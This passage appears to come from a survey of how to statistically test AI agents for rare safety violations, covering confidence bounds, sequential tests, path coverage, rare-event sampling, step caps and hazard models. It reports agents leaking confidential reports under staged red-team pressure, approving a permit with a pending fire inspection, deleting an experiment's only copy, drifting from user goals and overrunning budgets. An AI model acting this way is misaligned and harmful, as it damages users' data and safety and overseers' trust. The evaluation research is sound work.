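Researchers use the same formula for robots and other learned controllers. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the figures for 20 and 50 trials, and *CORE-RL* (2026) calculates that a 5% bound requires about 45 clean episodes at 90% confidence. At 95% confidence, it would require 59. The method still works if there is a violation, but the bound rises. With one violation in 100 runs, it is 4.7% instead of 3.0%.

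The formula doesn't contain n, so a hundred clean runs give a bound of 3% whether each run has five steps or fifty. With fifty-step runs, the bound covers any violation in the first fifty steps instead of only the first five. Running the agent for more steps therefore extends the claim to later violations, but lowering the bound takes more runs.

A clean record is also weak evidence about whether a rare violation is rare enough. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, compares how likely a clean record is at two rates of harm. With 520 prompts, the size of the well-known AdvBench benchmark, a clean record is about 14 times as likely if the rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, which is useful evidence for the lower rate. But it is only about 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it barely helps to tell those two rates apart.

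### Which tasks and users does the bound apply to?

The bound applies to whatever the tester sampled from. A hundred repetitions of one request give a bound for that request, worded that way, with the same model, tools and starting data. A hundred requests drawn at random from a company's customer messages, with one run each, give a bound on the average chance of a violation for that company's customers. If the tester made up the hundred requests, the bound covers only that mix of requests, because they aren't a random sample from any group of users.

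An average failure rate can hide a serious problem for a few people. A 3% average across all passengers might mean that every passenger faces a 3% risk, or that the agent always fails the 3% who are booking for a child. A bound for one wording also may not hold for another. Angell and colleagues found that rewording not meant to trick the model could change the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

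The runs must also be independent. Suppose a tester chooses five requests at random and runs each 20 times. If violations depend entirely on the request, the tester effectively has five observations instead of 100, and the bound for customers in general is 45%, not 3%. *Physical AI* warns that robot trials may be correlated because they share a setup or an operator. Agent runs can also be correlated if they share a booking database and an early run leaves it in an unusual state.

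None of these bounds covers an attacker who searches for a request that works. A tester can imitate such an attacker, and Kaur shows that a well-designed attack can provide much more evidence per attempt than ordinary prompts. In an invented example, an attack works on 90% of attempts against unsafe models and 10% of attempts against safe ones. One failed attempt then provides as much evidence of safety as about 4,400 prompts that produce no harmful response, on a benchmark that distinguishes a harm rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. But an attack that worked equally often on both kinds of model would provide no evidence, however high its success rate.

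The number of requests an agent handles also matters. If 300 clean runs put a 1% upper bound on the violation rate of an airline's agent, and the agent handles 10,000 requests a day, it could still average up to 100 violations a day.

### Testing the steps of a rare path separately

The path with five unlikely choices takes 300,000 runs to find because the tester has to wait for the agent to make all five in the same run. Preparing the situation before each choice and testing the agent there would take far fewer runs. Developers already do this for dangerous tasks with several stages, such as setting up computing infrastructure and then acquiring resources.

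In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) work out what such a test shows if the agent fails every time. They take a task with four stages and ten failed attempts at each, and ask how many attempts a deployed agent could make before its chance of completing the task might exceed 1%, at 97.5% confidence. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, it could make at least 169 attempts, counting each try at a single stage as one attempt. If the agent keeps its progress, it could make only ten. The same 40 failures support very different claims, depending on what the agent can save between attempts. A coding agent that writes its partial results to a file is closer to the second case.

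These calculations assume that the agent can't skip a stage or find another route. They also assume that the chance of success measured from a prepared state is at least as high as after anything that could happen in real use. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the test doesn't check this.

It isn't enough for the assumption to hold on average. Suppose a hidden factor is present in 10% of runs, and the agent succeeds at every stage when it is present and fails at every stage when it is absent. Testing two stages separately would show a 10% chance of success at each, and multiplying these would give a 1% chance of completing both. The real chance is 10%, because the successes occur in the same runs.

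The same could be true of the five unlikely choices. If the agent misreads the request at the start 10% of the time, and makes all five choices whenever it does, the path has a probability of 10%, not 0.001%. A tester would need only 29 full runs for a 95% chance of seeing it. This is a good reason to do some complete runs even when testing stage by stage.

### AgentAssay's verdicts

Bhardwaj's *AgentAssay* turns repeated runs into one of three verdicts. The developer sets a required pass rate, and the tool calculates a 95% confidence interval for the true rate. The agent passes if the whole interval is at or above the requirement and fails if the whole interval is below it. Otherwise the result is inconclusive.

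In Bhardwaj's example, the requirement is 85% and the agent passes 90% of its runs. The confidence interval's lower bound is about 79% after 50 runs and about 83% after 100, so both results are inconclusive. After 200 runs it is just above 85%, so the agent passes. An ordinary test would have reported a pass after 50 runs because 90% is more than 85%.

Safety requirements are usually much stricter. If the developer requires 99% of runs to be free of violations, an agent needs 381 clean runs to pass under *AgentAssay*'s formula. This is more than the 299 needed for a one-sided bound of 1%, because the tool's interval also allows for error in the other direction.

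To save money, *AgentAssay* can use a sequential test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s. After each run, the test compares how well two hypotheses explain the results so far, such as a pass rate of 90% and one of 80%. It stops as soon as the evidence for one is strong enough. In Bhardwaj's experiments it stopped after an average of 22 runs, compared with 100 for a fixed-length test. However, the agents passed every run in that comparison, and their tasks were short, with GPT-5.2 producing an average of 112 tokens per run. Bhardwaj didn't test agents that take hundreds of steps or face deliberate manipulation.

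A sequential test saves few if any runs when violations are rare and none occur during testing. Suppose a tester wants to distinguish a violation rate of 0.1% from one of 1%, with a 10% risk of passing the worse agent and a 5% risk of failing the better one. The sequential test needs 249 runs without a violation to pass an agent, while a fixed test with the same risk of passing the worse agent needs 230. The sequential test is more useful when the agent is unsafe, because two violations in the first 100 runs are enough to fail the agent.

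### How many paths remain unseen?

*AgentAssay*'s path coverage needs an estimate of how many different paths the agent could follow. One of its two methods is Chao1, which ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area. If the tester has seen d different paths, of which f₁ occurred exactly once and f₂ exactly twice, the estimate is

```
total paths = d + f₁² / (2 × f₂)
```

Suppose 200 runs followed 40 different paths, with 20 seen once and 8 seen twice. The estimated total is 40 + 20²/(2 × 8), or 65 paths, so the runs covered about 62% of the estimated total.

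The same counts give the chance that the next run will follow a new path. By the Good-Turing estimate, it is about f₁ divided by the number of runs, which here is 20/200, or 10%. We can see why by picking one of the 200 runs at random and treating it as if it came after the other 199. Its path is new if it is one of the 20 seen only once, and the chance of picking one of those is 10%.

These data show 62% coverage and a 90% chance that the next run will follow a path already covered. The 25 missing paths together account for about 10% of runs, so each is rare, but any of them could be the dangerous one.

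*STADS* (Böhme, 2018) introduced these methods to software testing by treating each kind of program behavior as a species. In one example, a tool generated 973 million random inputs for an image-processing program over a week. It found 5,392 paths, and the Chao1 estimate of the total was 5,408. Agent testers have far smaller samples, so their estimates are much less stable. If the next run in the agent example above repeated a path seen only once before, coverage would rise from 62% to 67%, even though the tester had found nothing new. If it found a new path, coverage would fall to 60%. Bhardwaj acknowledges that coverage can fall this way as testers add runs.

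Chao1 also tends to underestimate the total number of paths, which makes coverage look better than it is. The formula is accurate when the unseen paths are about as likely as those seen once. If they are much rarer, the counts don't reflect them, and Böhme describes the result as a lower bound. Suppose the agent in the example has another 1,000 paths, each with a probability of one in a million. About 82% of the time, 200 runs would miss all of them. In those cases the estimate would still be 65 paths, although the true total would be over 1,000 and real coverage below 4%.

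A tester who has seen no violations can also use the Good-Turing estimate as an upper bound on the probability of one. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explains that the first error would be a new discovery, so its probability should be no higher than that of any new discovery. In the example, this gives a bound of about 10%, but the formula for clean runs gives 1.5% for the same 200 runs without counting any paths. And if every observed path had occurred at least twice, the Good-Turing estimate would be zero, which is clearly not a safe upper bound after only 200 runs. Counting paths is more useful for deciding whether to continue testing than for bounding the probability of a violation.

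Both estimates assume that the method of choosing tests doesn't change. Böhme's framework also requires an input to produce the same behavior every time, but it can treat random choices as part of the input, which makes it suitable for agents. The assumption about choosing tests is easier to break. *AgentAssay* can write new requests to reach paths that it has rarely seen, and the 10% would then describe those requests instead of the ones users make. In Böhme's example, the tool changed its choices based on what it had found. A forecast made ten minutes into the test predicted that coverage of the program's statements would be 72% five minutes later, but it was 83%.

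### Estimating rare behavior without waiting for it

ChatGPT reportedly receives more than 2.5 billion messages a day, so a behavior that occurs once in a million replies would occur about 2,500 times a day. Liu, Didier and colleagues estimate in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) that measuring a probability of one in 100,000 by ordinary sampling takes about a million replies. Several groups have found methods that need fewer replies.

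Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, then correct the estimate for that change. Suppose 20% of the altered model's replies are harmful, and each of those is 1,000 times as likely as it would be from the original model. Each harmful reply then counts as a thousandth of a reply, so the estimate for the original model is 0.02%. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer replies than ordinary sampling to get matching results, and could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 replies.

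Yang and colleagues altered the model's weights instead and tested their method on events as rare as one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million, 95% of the estimates on GPT-2 Small were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, on average. That is rough, but useful if you otherwise wouldn't know whether the risk is one in a thousand or one in a billion. The larger of their two models had only 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the estimates required so much sampling.

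Long runs are difficult for importance sampling. The correction for a reply is the product of the corrections for all its tokens, so small differences build up. If the altered model makes each token just 2% more likely, a 500-token reply becomes about 20,000 times as likely, and an agent's run may contain dozens of replies that long. A few replies with unusually large corrections can then dominate the estimate.

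Some methods also return an estimate of zero when they fail to find the behavior, which a developer could easily mistake for evidence of safety. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) presents a method that returns these zeros less often, and a way of scoring estimates that can penalize underestimates more than overestimates.

These methods estimate the risk for a given request, whereas Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the worst risk across many requests. They measure the probability of a harmful reply to each request in a small test set, fit a curve to the ten highest values, and extend it to a larger number of requests. When they used 900 requests to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The forecasts assume that users'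 requests resemble those in the test, so they don't predict the risk when people start using a model in new ways.

Liu and colleagues' method may be the easiest to adapt to an agent's steps. It starts many replies, pauses them at intervals, and groups them by how likely they seem to lead to the rare behavior. It then copies replies from the promising groups and drops some of the others. If four copies replace a partial reply that had a weight of 0.01, each gets a weight of 0.0025, so the copying doesn't bias the estimate. Grouping the replies badly makes the estimate less precise but doesn't bias it either.

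A tester could do something similar with the path that needs five unlikely choices. After 100 runs, about ten will have made the first choice. The tester saves those ten, starts 100 new runs from them, and repeats this for each later choice. This takes 500 partial runs instead of 300,000 complete ones, and the estimate would usually be within a factor of about four if the saved runs are similarly likely to continue along the path. Because the agent reached each saved state by itself, the tester doesn't have to assume that an artificial starting point is realistic. However, the tester needs to know which path to look for, perhaps from an exhaustive search of the harness, and must be able to copy the environment along with the history. Copying is easy for a folder of files or a test database, but not if the agent has already emailed a real customer.

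## What does a depth limit mean when the agent decides when to stop?

An agent might finish one task in four steps and still be working on another when the tester's cap stops it at step 50. If neither run has broken a rule by then, both count as safe to depth 50. But the test doesn't show what the agent would have done in the second run if it had been allowed to continue.

### How a run can end

In *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (Lamb, Golinski and colleagues, 2026), a run ends at whichever of three events comes first: the agent takes a special action to declare that it has finished, the environment ends the run (for example, because the agent has completed its mission in a simple game), or the run reaches the maximum number of steps. The agent that repaired auth.ts had no such action and finished by sending a reply that requested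 no tools. Outside a benchmark, an error, a person or an automatic monitor can also end a run.

| What ends the run | Could the agent have broken a rule later in the run? |
|---|---|
| The agent finishes | No |
| The environment ends the run | No |
| The cap | Yes |
| An error, such as a lost connection | Yes, unless the same error would also end the run in real use |
| A person or monitor | Yes, if nobody had stepped in |

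An agent may also try to stop and fail. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) counts attempts to stop separately from actual stops, because some harnesses don't carry out the agent's request.

### A limit in the code may not limit the loop

The agent without a cap that Hou and colleagues examine comes from an open-source project called Bisheng. In simplified form, its loop looks like this:

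```
reason = none
while reason is none or reason is "tool_calls":
    reply = call the model with messages
    reason = the reason the model gives for ending its reply
    for each tool that reply requests:
        if the tool is web search:
            add the reply and the search request to messages
        otherwise:
            leave the inner loop
return reply
```

"Leave the inner loop" ends only the pass over the requested tools. If the first tool the model requests isn't web search, the code adds nothing to the messages and calls the model again with the same input.

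Hou and colleagues wrote a program that looks for such loops in source code and ran it on 6,549 repositories of agents written in Python. The team confirmed 68 of the 74 possible cases it reported, in 47 projects. That is less than 1% of the repositories, but the program doesn't find every case. Two other tools that the team ran on 264 of the repositories found seven more.

Some of these loops continue after the model stops requesting tools. In a virtual assistant published by NVIDIA, if the model returns an empty reply, the code calls it again with a request for "a real output", and there is no limit on the number of retries.

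Most agent frameworks let developers set a limit, but the limit may not cover the part that repeats. Suppose an agent can take at most ten steps per attempt, and an evaluator sends rejected work back for another attempt. The evaluator can reject the work any number of times, so the total number of steps has no limit.

The program can also miss a limit that exists. In all six of its false alarms, the loop had an effective limit that was hard to find, such as a counter outside the loop or a framework's default of three iterations. A tester is safer counting model calls as they happen, at a point in the harness that every call must pass through, than relying on a limit found in the code.

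### Reporting how many runs the cap cut off

In bounded model checking, an unwinding assertion checks that the loop has finished by the chosen depth. A tester can do something similar for an agent by reporting the share of runs that the depth limit cut off. This can't prove that every run finishes within the limit, because the agent's choices are random. If the limit cuts off none of 100 independent runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of runs it would cut off is about 3%.

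Suppose a tester does 100 independent runs with a cap of 50 steps and stops any run in which the agent breaks a rule. The agent finishes 60 runs without a violation, the cap cuts off 36, and the agent breaks a rule in the other 4.

The estimated chance of a violation within 50 steps is 4%, with a 95% upper bound of 8.9%. The 36 cut-off runs don't bias this estimate, because the tester watched each of them for the full 50 steps. But they leave a wide range for the share of the 100 runs that would eventually have broken a rule, from 4% if none of the 36 would have to 40% if all of them would have. With only two cut-off runs, the range would have been 4% to 6%.

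Leaving out the cut-off runs doesn't help. The tester would then report 4 violations in 64 runs, or 6.3%, which estimates neither the chance of a violation within 50 steps nor the chance of one eventually. The runs that finish early probably involve easier tasks, so they may not represent the runs that were cut off.

Published evaluations rarely give readers enough information to do this calculation. Bouke reviewed 102 evaluations of agent safety from January 2025 to September 2026 and found that 79 didn't distinguish running out of budget from failing the task. (This includes evaluations that simply didn't mention the distinction.)

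The tester should also measure the cap and the depth in the same unit. With a cap on tokens, a run with long replies might end at step 30 and one with short replies at step 80. If the agent writes longer replies when a task is going badly, the cap ends the worst runs first, and the runs that reach step 50 make the agent look safer than it is. Bouke therefore requires a cut-off that the tester fixes in advance and that doesn't depend on what happens in the run.

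Runs that a person cuts off don't meet this requirement, because people tend to step in when a run looks dangerous. Reporting those runs separately is better than assuming they would have gone on like the rest.

### Why a finished run isn't missing data

Medical researchers face a similar problem when patients leave a study early. If a patient moves away and researchers lose track of them, statisticians call the record censored. If a patient dies of another cause, they call the death a competing event. *Pitfalls in time-to-event analysis of registry data* (Alligon, Mahlaoui and Bouaziz, 2024) explains that the disease can still return after censoring, but not after a competing event. It cites a study of stem-cell transplants in which the estimated five-year risk of relapse was 51.5% when the analysis treated deaths as censored, and 31.6% when it correctly treated them as competing events.

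In the example of 100 runs, the 36 that the cap cut off are censored, and the 60 that the agent finished had a competing event. Suppose that all 60 finished at step 10 and the 4 violations happened at step 40. The risk of a violation by step 50 is then 4%, because a run that ends at step 10 can't break a rule at step 40. Treating the finished runs as censored would give 10%, since 4 of the 40 runs still going at step 40 broke a rule. This amounts to assuming that the finished runs would have gone wrong just as often if they had continued. The 10% is still useful to someone who wants the risk at step 40 in runs that last that long.

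Some studies have no competing events. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) measures how long agents wait before claiming a reward, with a limit of 20 steps. A run ends only when the agent claims the reward or reaches the limit, so it makes sense to treat every run that reaches the limit as censored.

An agent's habit of finishing also reduces the chance of a violation. Let v be the chance that a run still in progress breaks a rule at the next step, and s the chance that it ends in some other way. If both stay the same throughout the run, Bouke's model gives

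```
chance of a violation within n steps
    = v / (v + s) × (1 - (1 - v - s)^n)
```

With v = 1% and s = 9%, the chance that the agent breaks a rule within 50 steps is 9.9%, and it never exceeds 10% however many steps the agent can take. If the developer then tells the agent to be more persistent and s falls to 1%, the chance rises to 32% within 50 steps and approaches 50% in longer runs. This happens even though the agent is no more likely to break a rule at any given step. In real agents v and s won't be constant, but the example shows why a developer should repeat a depth-50 test after changing how readily the agent stops.

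### How much a cap can hide

The best evidence on what happens beyond a cap comes from capability tests. The UK AI Security Institute gives agents different token budgets and measures how many tasks they complete. If the success rate is still rising when the budget runs out, the institute's *More compute, more capability* treats the score as a lower bound on the agent's ability.

Agents can do much better with a larger token budget. In AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, agents attempted two simulated attacks with 32 and 7 stages. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a plateau. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that, on a set of shorter tasks, agents solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs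 with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, so a single run can be affordable without a low cap.

A fixed budget affects long tasks most. AISI measures the length of a cyber task by how long a human expert would need, and estimates the longest task a model can complete 80% of the time. For the best recent models, this was about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. A safety test with a fixed cap likewise covers short tasks from beginning to end but only the opening of long ones.

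AISI still uses the 2.5-million-token cap for some comparisons because, according to its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, recent models would otherwise solve too many of the tasks for the estimate to be calculated. AISI acknowledges that the cap understates what the models can do. A cap that works well for comparing models can therefore be far too low for ruling out a dangerous ability.

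Larger budgets don't help on every task. On a healthcare benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI suggests that extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. These results also come from tasks the agent was trying to complete, and unintended violations may follow a different pattern.

### What the harness does at the cap

Reaching the cap can force an answer that the agent hasn't chosen to give. In *Sequent-Prover*, Ganguly, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to answer questions with the help of a logic solver. The agent normally finishes by submitting an answer, but after ten steps the harness takes whatever the model last wrote as its answer. The harness marks these runs, so the team can tell forced answers from submitted ones.

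Stopping an agent between two actions can cause a safety violation. Suppose an airline's agent is swapping two passengers' seats, and the cap stops it after it has cancelled one passenger's seat assignment. That passenger now has no seat, although the agent might have assigned one at the next step. If the airline uses the same cap in deployment, the tester should count this as a real violation and the developer should fix the harness, for example by having it undo unfinished changes. If the airline has no such cap, the violation was caused by the test's cap.

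### Agents that know their budget

A cap can also affect earlier steps if the agent knows about it. *Budget-Aware Tool Use Enables Effective Agent Scaling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested a web search agent that didn't know its limit. It averaged 13.8 searches with a limit of 30 and 14.2 with a limit of 100, because it usually finished well before either limit. With a limit of ten, telling the agent after each tool call how many it had left raised its accuracy from 10.3% to 12.8%, about the same as the uninformed agent's accuracy with a limit of 100.

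If an agent doesn't know its cap, a tester can run it for up to 100 steps and use the first 50 steps of each run to estimate what would happen with a cap of 50. If the agent does know, the cap may change its behavior from the start, so the tester needs separate runs for each cap. Bouke makes the same point about applying results to a different budget, and found that it is unclear in 90 of the 102 evaluations whether the agent knew its budget.

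Telling an agent its budget doesn't ensure that it will stop in time. Lamb and colleagues told agents their total and remaining budget at every step but let them continue after it ran out. Without further training, the larger of their two models stayed within its token budget in fewer than half of its runs. Training that penalized exceeding the budget helped a lot, but no method achieved perfect compliance across all budgets and tasks.

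The training also changed how much the agents did in each step. Three of the trained agents made about 1.9 tool calls per step when limited to ten steps, and about 1.5 or 1.6 when limited to 32. Halving the step limit may therefore cut the number of actions by less than half.

Agents are also poor at judging how much more budget they need. In *BAGEN* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026), five leading models reviewed their own runs and, at each step, could either estimate the budget still needed to finish or declare the task impossible. In all four test environments, every model underestimated the budget it needed more often than it overestimated it. In runs that went on to fail, the models usually recognized the failure only in the last fifth of the run.

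Stopping a run as soon as the model declared the task impossible saved 28% to 64% of the tokens in failed runs and lowered the success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. This could reduce the number of runs that reach the cap, but it can't replace a cap in the harness, because the declaration often comes too late.

### When a cap in real use closes the gap

If the company that deploys the agent also stops every run at step 50, the 36 cut-off runs would end at the same point in real use, and what the agent might have done at step 51 would no longer matter. The 4% would then be an estimate for complete runs, if the users' tasks resemble those in the test, the agent has the same information about the cap, and the harness does the same thing when it stops a run.

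An enforced cap is therefore a useful safety measure, but the company may not keep it for long. If the cap leaves 36% of tasks unfinished, the company has a strong reason to allow more steps, and AISI points out that larger budgets become more affordable as token prices fall. The result for 50 steps would not cover any steps the company adds.

Users can also get around the cap by resuming a session. If a task stops at step 50 and the user types "continue", many products would give the agent another 50 steps with the same history or a summary of it. Users are most likely to resume the 36 unfinished tasks, and the test covered none of the steps after the 50th.

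Saved memory causes a similar problem even when the user starts a new task. If an agent leaves notes for itself, its next run begins at step 1 with information that the tested agent didn't have. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated that an agent that keeps its progress between attempts can be much more likely to complete a dangerous task. The agent could also start a program that keeps running after the harness stops calling the model.

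When an agent starts sub-agents to handle parts of its task, the number of steps can multiply. If an agent with a 50-step cap starts one sub-agent at every step, and each sub-agent has its own 50-step cap, a single request can lead to 2,550 steps.

The risk can grow in the same way. If ten sub-agents each have a 4% chance of breaking a rule and their runs are independent, the chance that at least one will is about 34%. But sub-agents that share a model and files are unlikely to be independent. Bouke shows that, without independence, the chance could be anywhere from 4% to 40%.

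The developer can prevent most of this by setting one limit for the whole task and counting every model call against it, including those by sub-agents and in resumed sessions. Hou and colleagues similarly recommend that frameworks apply limits along the entire path that can repeat. Saved notes need a separate solution because they can outlast the task. The developer can delete them between tasks, or the tester can start some runs with notes the agent wrote in earlier runs.

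## At what depth do unsafe actions appear, and what follows for longer runs?

In published tests, agents have broken safety rules as early as their first reply and as late as their nineteenth exchange with a user. Much of this spread comes from how the tests are designed, especially how soon the simulated user asks for something forbidden.

### Attackers that wait

*BLINDSPOT* (Asif, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as workplace assistants. In one scenario, a finance analyst asks the agent to find and summarize a confidential report, which nobody may send outside the company without a manager's approval. A language model plays the user and, when that user is an attacker, reads each of the agent's replies before writing the next message. The runs last 14.7 turns on average. A turn is one exchange with the user and can include several tool calls, so turn 11 may be deeper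 than step 11.

The paper plots when the violation occurred in each of 16 unsafe runs. None of the 16 agents had broken a rule by turn 4, so a test that stopped there would have missed every violation. Three agents had broken a rule by turn 5, eight by turn 11 and thirteen by turn 13. The last violation came at turn 19.

These 16 runs are a small selection from a dataset with more than 500 unsafe runs, but chance alone probably doesn't explain the delay. If a violation had been equally likely at each of the 19 turns, the chance of all 16 falling after turn 4 would be only about 2%.

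The timing of the attacker's requests is a more likely explanation. In one type of attack, the simulated user makes only legitimate requests at first, then mentions a deadline or claims that someone has already given approval, and only then asks for the forbidden action. An agent is unlikely to send a report to an outsider before anyone has asked it to. Of the 22 types of attack, 14 proceed in stages and only three can consist of a single request. Unsafe actions at the eleventh turn therefore reflect how long the attacker waits as much as how the agent behaves.

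Asif and colleagues also ran the same combinations of scenario and attack with different limits on the number of turns. Eleven of the 13 models sometimes acted unsafely with a limit of one turn. The table shows the percentage of attacks that led to a violation for four of the models.

| Model | 1 turn | 4 turns | 8 turns | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
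| GPT-4o | 5 | 11 | 17 | 22 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 18 | 35 | 47 | 58 |

For Mistral Large 3, a four-turn limit revealed more than half of the violations that appeared in full runs. The plot of 16 runs looks very different. One possible reason is that the attacker's instructions include the turn limit, so an attacker with only one turn may ask for the forbidden action immediately. The columns would then describe different attacks rather than one attack stopped at different points.

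More turns also give an attacker more chances to adapt. Attacks on GPT-4o succeeded 22% of the time when the attacker could see its replies and 11% when it couldn't. Some agents also refused at first and gave in later, as GPT-4o did in 27% of the runs in which it initially refused. The figures for attacks that succeeded after a refusal need some caution. For four models, this reported share is higher than the share of attacks that succeeded at all, so the two sets of figures can't describe the same runs.

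### Attackers that push from the start

*ForesightSafety-SAGE* (Jia, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used simulated users who pressured the agent from their first message. In each turn, the agent makes one tool call or gives a final answer, so a turn is close to a step. Most runs had a limit of four turns. In 93 of 170 unsafe runs analyzed in detail (55%), the agent first did something unsafe in turn 1 or 2. That is roughly what we would expect if violations were spread evenly over the four turns.

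To find out what happens beyond a limit of four turns, the team ran 180 scenarios with that limit and again with a limit of ten. The tests used five models, with the same model for both runs of each scenario.

| Type of risk | Scenarios | Unsafe with 4 turns | Unsafe with 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-horizon instability | 35 | 22 (62.9%) | 28 (80.0%) |
| Objective drift | 35 | 22 (62.9%) | 22 (62.9%) |
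| The other 14 types | 110 | 34 (30.9%) | 39 (35.5%) |
| All | 180 | 78 (43.3%) | 89 (49.4%) |

Six of the 11 additional unsafe results were cases of long-horizon instability, in which small errors build up and the agent skips the final checks that would catch them. Six more turns did not change the total for objective drift, in which the agent gradually replaces the user's goal with another, even though drift also sounds like a problem of long runs.

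The net change of 11 scenarios combines changes in both directions. The significance test that Jia and colleagues report gives p = 0.035, which is possible with that net change only if 17 scenarios went from safe to unsafe and 6 went from unsafe to safe. In those six, the deeper test missed a violation that the shallower one had found, which can happen because the two tests used separate runs.

A language model labeled runs as safe or unsafe. In a separate check of 160 four-turn runs, its labels matched individual human labels 78% of the time, and pairs of people agreed with each other 80% of the time. An increase of six percentage points is small compared with that level of disagreement, although the same model labeled both sets of runs.

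### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

An agent can also go wrong without an attacker. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examines 2,518 runs of agents that fixed software, worked in a computer terminal or analyzed biological data. Annotators marked the first mistake in each run. In the 2,416 software and terminal runs, every step is also labeled correct or incorrect.

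In a benchmark drawn from these runs, the median first mistake in failed runs came at step 14 for software, step 7 for terminal work and step 2.5 for biology. The failed biology runs were also shorter, with a median of 9.5 steps compared with 23 and 24 for the other two. This makes it hard to choose a single depth that suits all three.

Mistakes came in clusters. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software and 5.3% of the time in terminal work. After a wrong step, the figures were 40.4% and 58.1%.

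One of the unsafe runs in *ForesightSafety-SAGE* shows how a mistake can turn into a violation. An agent reviewing a building permit checks the records, which show that a fire-safety inspection is still pending. At the next step, it writes a summary saying it found no problem. The simulated user then relies on this summary to ask for final approval, and the agent approves the permit.

This doesn't necessarily mean that the risk keeps growing in longer runs. If only the previous step mattered, a software agent's chance of making a wrong step would rise from 3.0% at the start to 4.8%, and a terminal agent's from 5.3% to 11%. Both would level off within about ten steps. Such feedback would be a good reason to test ten steps instead of two, but it wouldn't make step 500 riskier than step 50.

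Part of the clustering may also come from differences between tasks. An agent given a task too hard for it may take several wrong steps in a row even if none causes the next. Rahman and colleagues used two language models to separate fresh mistakes from consequences of earlier ones. They report that fresh mistakes made up 58% of mistakes in the first third of a run and 39% in the last third. The models agreed only moderately on which mistakes were fresh.

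Some effects do last. In one run, the disk filled up while an agent was building a project. The agent deleted the largest directory it found, which held the only copy of a long-running experiment, and the benchmark still scored the task as solved. As with the string buffers, a capacity limit determines how deep a test must go, so ten-step tests with an empty disk would never produce this situation.

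These mistakes are a poor substitute for data on safety violations. A separate audit of the same runs found 65 unsafe actions, mostly destructive operations on files, data or databases. Of these, 54% were in steps that the annotators had labeled correct. An unsafe step can still help finish the task, as when an agent deletes a directory to free up space. The audit's results also depended heavily on which language model was the judge. One flagged 3 solved runs with an irreversible destructive action, and the other flagged 14.

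Measuring the depth of a violation also requires finding the step where it occurred. When Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to locate the first mistake in a failed run, none found the exact step in more than a third of software or terminal runs. GPT-5.5 was off by an average of about seven steps in both kinds of run. For a rule that can be checked against recorded tool calls, such as a ban on deleting files outside a project folder, an ordinary program would locate the violation much more reliably.

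### From the risk per step to the risk per run

The hazard at step k is the probability that a run breaks a rule at that step, given that it hasn't broken one before. Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, prove what happens if the hazard never falls below some value e:

```
chance of a violation within n steps ≥ 1 - (1 - e)^n
```

A run's chance of getting through the first step safely is at most 1 − e. The same is true at each later step for the runs that are still safe, so the chance of getting through n steps safely is at most (1 − e)^n. This bound holds even if the hazard at each step depends on everything that has happened so far.

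If e is 0.001, the chance of a violation is at least 5% within 50 steps and 63% within 1,000. If the hazard is exactly 0.001 at every step, the agent has a half-life of about 693 steps. Half of all runs will include a violation by then, and three-quarters will within twice as many steps. A tester who knew that the hazard was constant could measure it at one depth and calculate the risk at any other.

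Shen and colleagues count only the steps at which an agent has an opportunity to break a rule. For a rule about deleting files, these are the steps at which the agent might delete something. If there is one such opportunity every ten steps, a run of 1,000 steps has 100 of them. A hazard of 0.001 per opportunity then gives about a 10% chance of a violation, compared with 63% if the same hazard applied at every step.

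The hazard may also fall as a run continues, and then the result depends on how fast it falls. Suppose the hazard at step k is 1/(k + 1), which is 1/2 at the first step, 1/3 at the second and 1/4 at the third. The chance of surviving n steps is 1/(n + 1), which approaches zero, so every run eventually breaks a rule. With a hazard of 1/(k + 1)², the chance of surviving n steps is

```
(n + 2) / (2 × (n + 1))
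```

When the hazard at step k is 1/(k + 1)², the share of runs still safe approaches one half, so half of all runs never break a rule however long they last. Some runs stay safe forever only if the hazards of all the steps add up to a finite number, which here is about 0.64. A hazard of 1/(k + 1) also falls towards zero, but its sum grows without limit, so the share of runs still safe falls to zero. Shen and colleagues give another example with a finite sum, in which the hazard halves at every step and about 29% of runs stay safe forever.

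No finite test can show whether all of an agent's runs would eventually fail. For example, an agent that has not yet broken a rule might have a 1/(k + 1)² chance of doing so at step k. A second agent might have the same chance up to step 50, then stay at the step-50 value of about 0.0004. By step 100, 49.5% of the first agent's runs and 50.0% of the second's have broken a rule, and detecting that difference would take a huge number of runs. By step 1,000, the figures are 50% and 65%. Eventually all of the second agent's runs fail, while half of the first agent's never do. Running both agents for 1,000 steps would reveal the difference, but another pair of agents could differ only after step 1,000.

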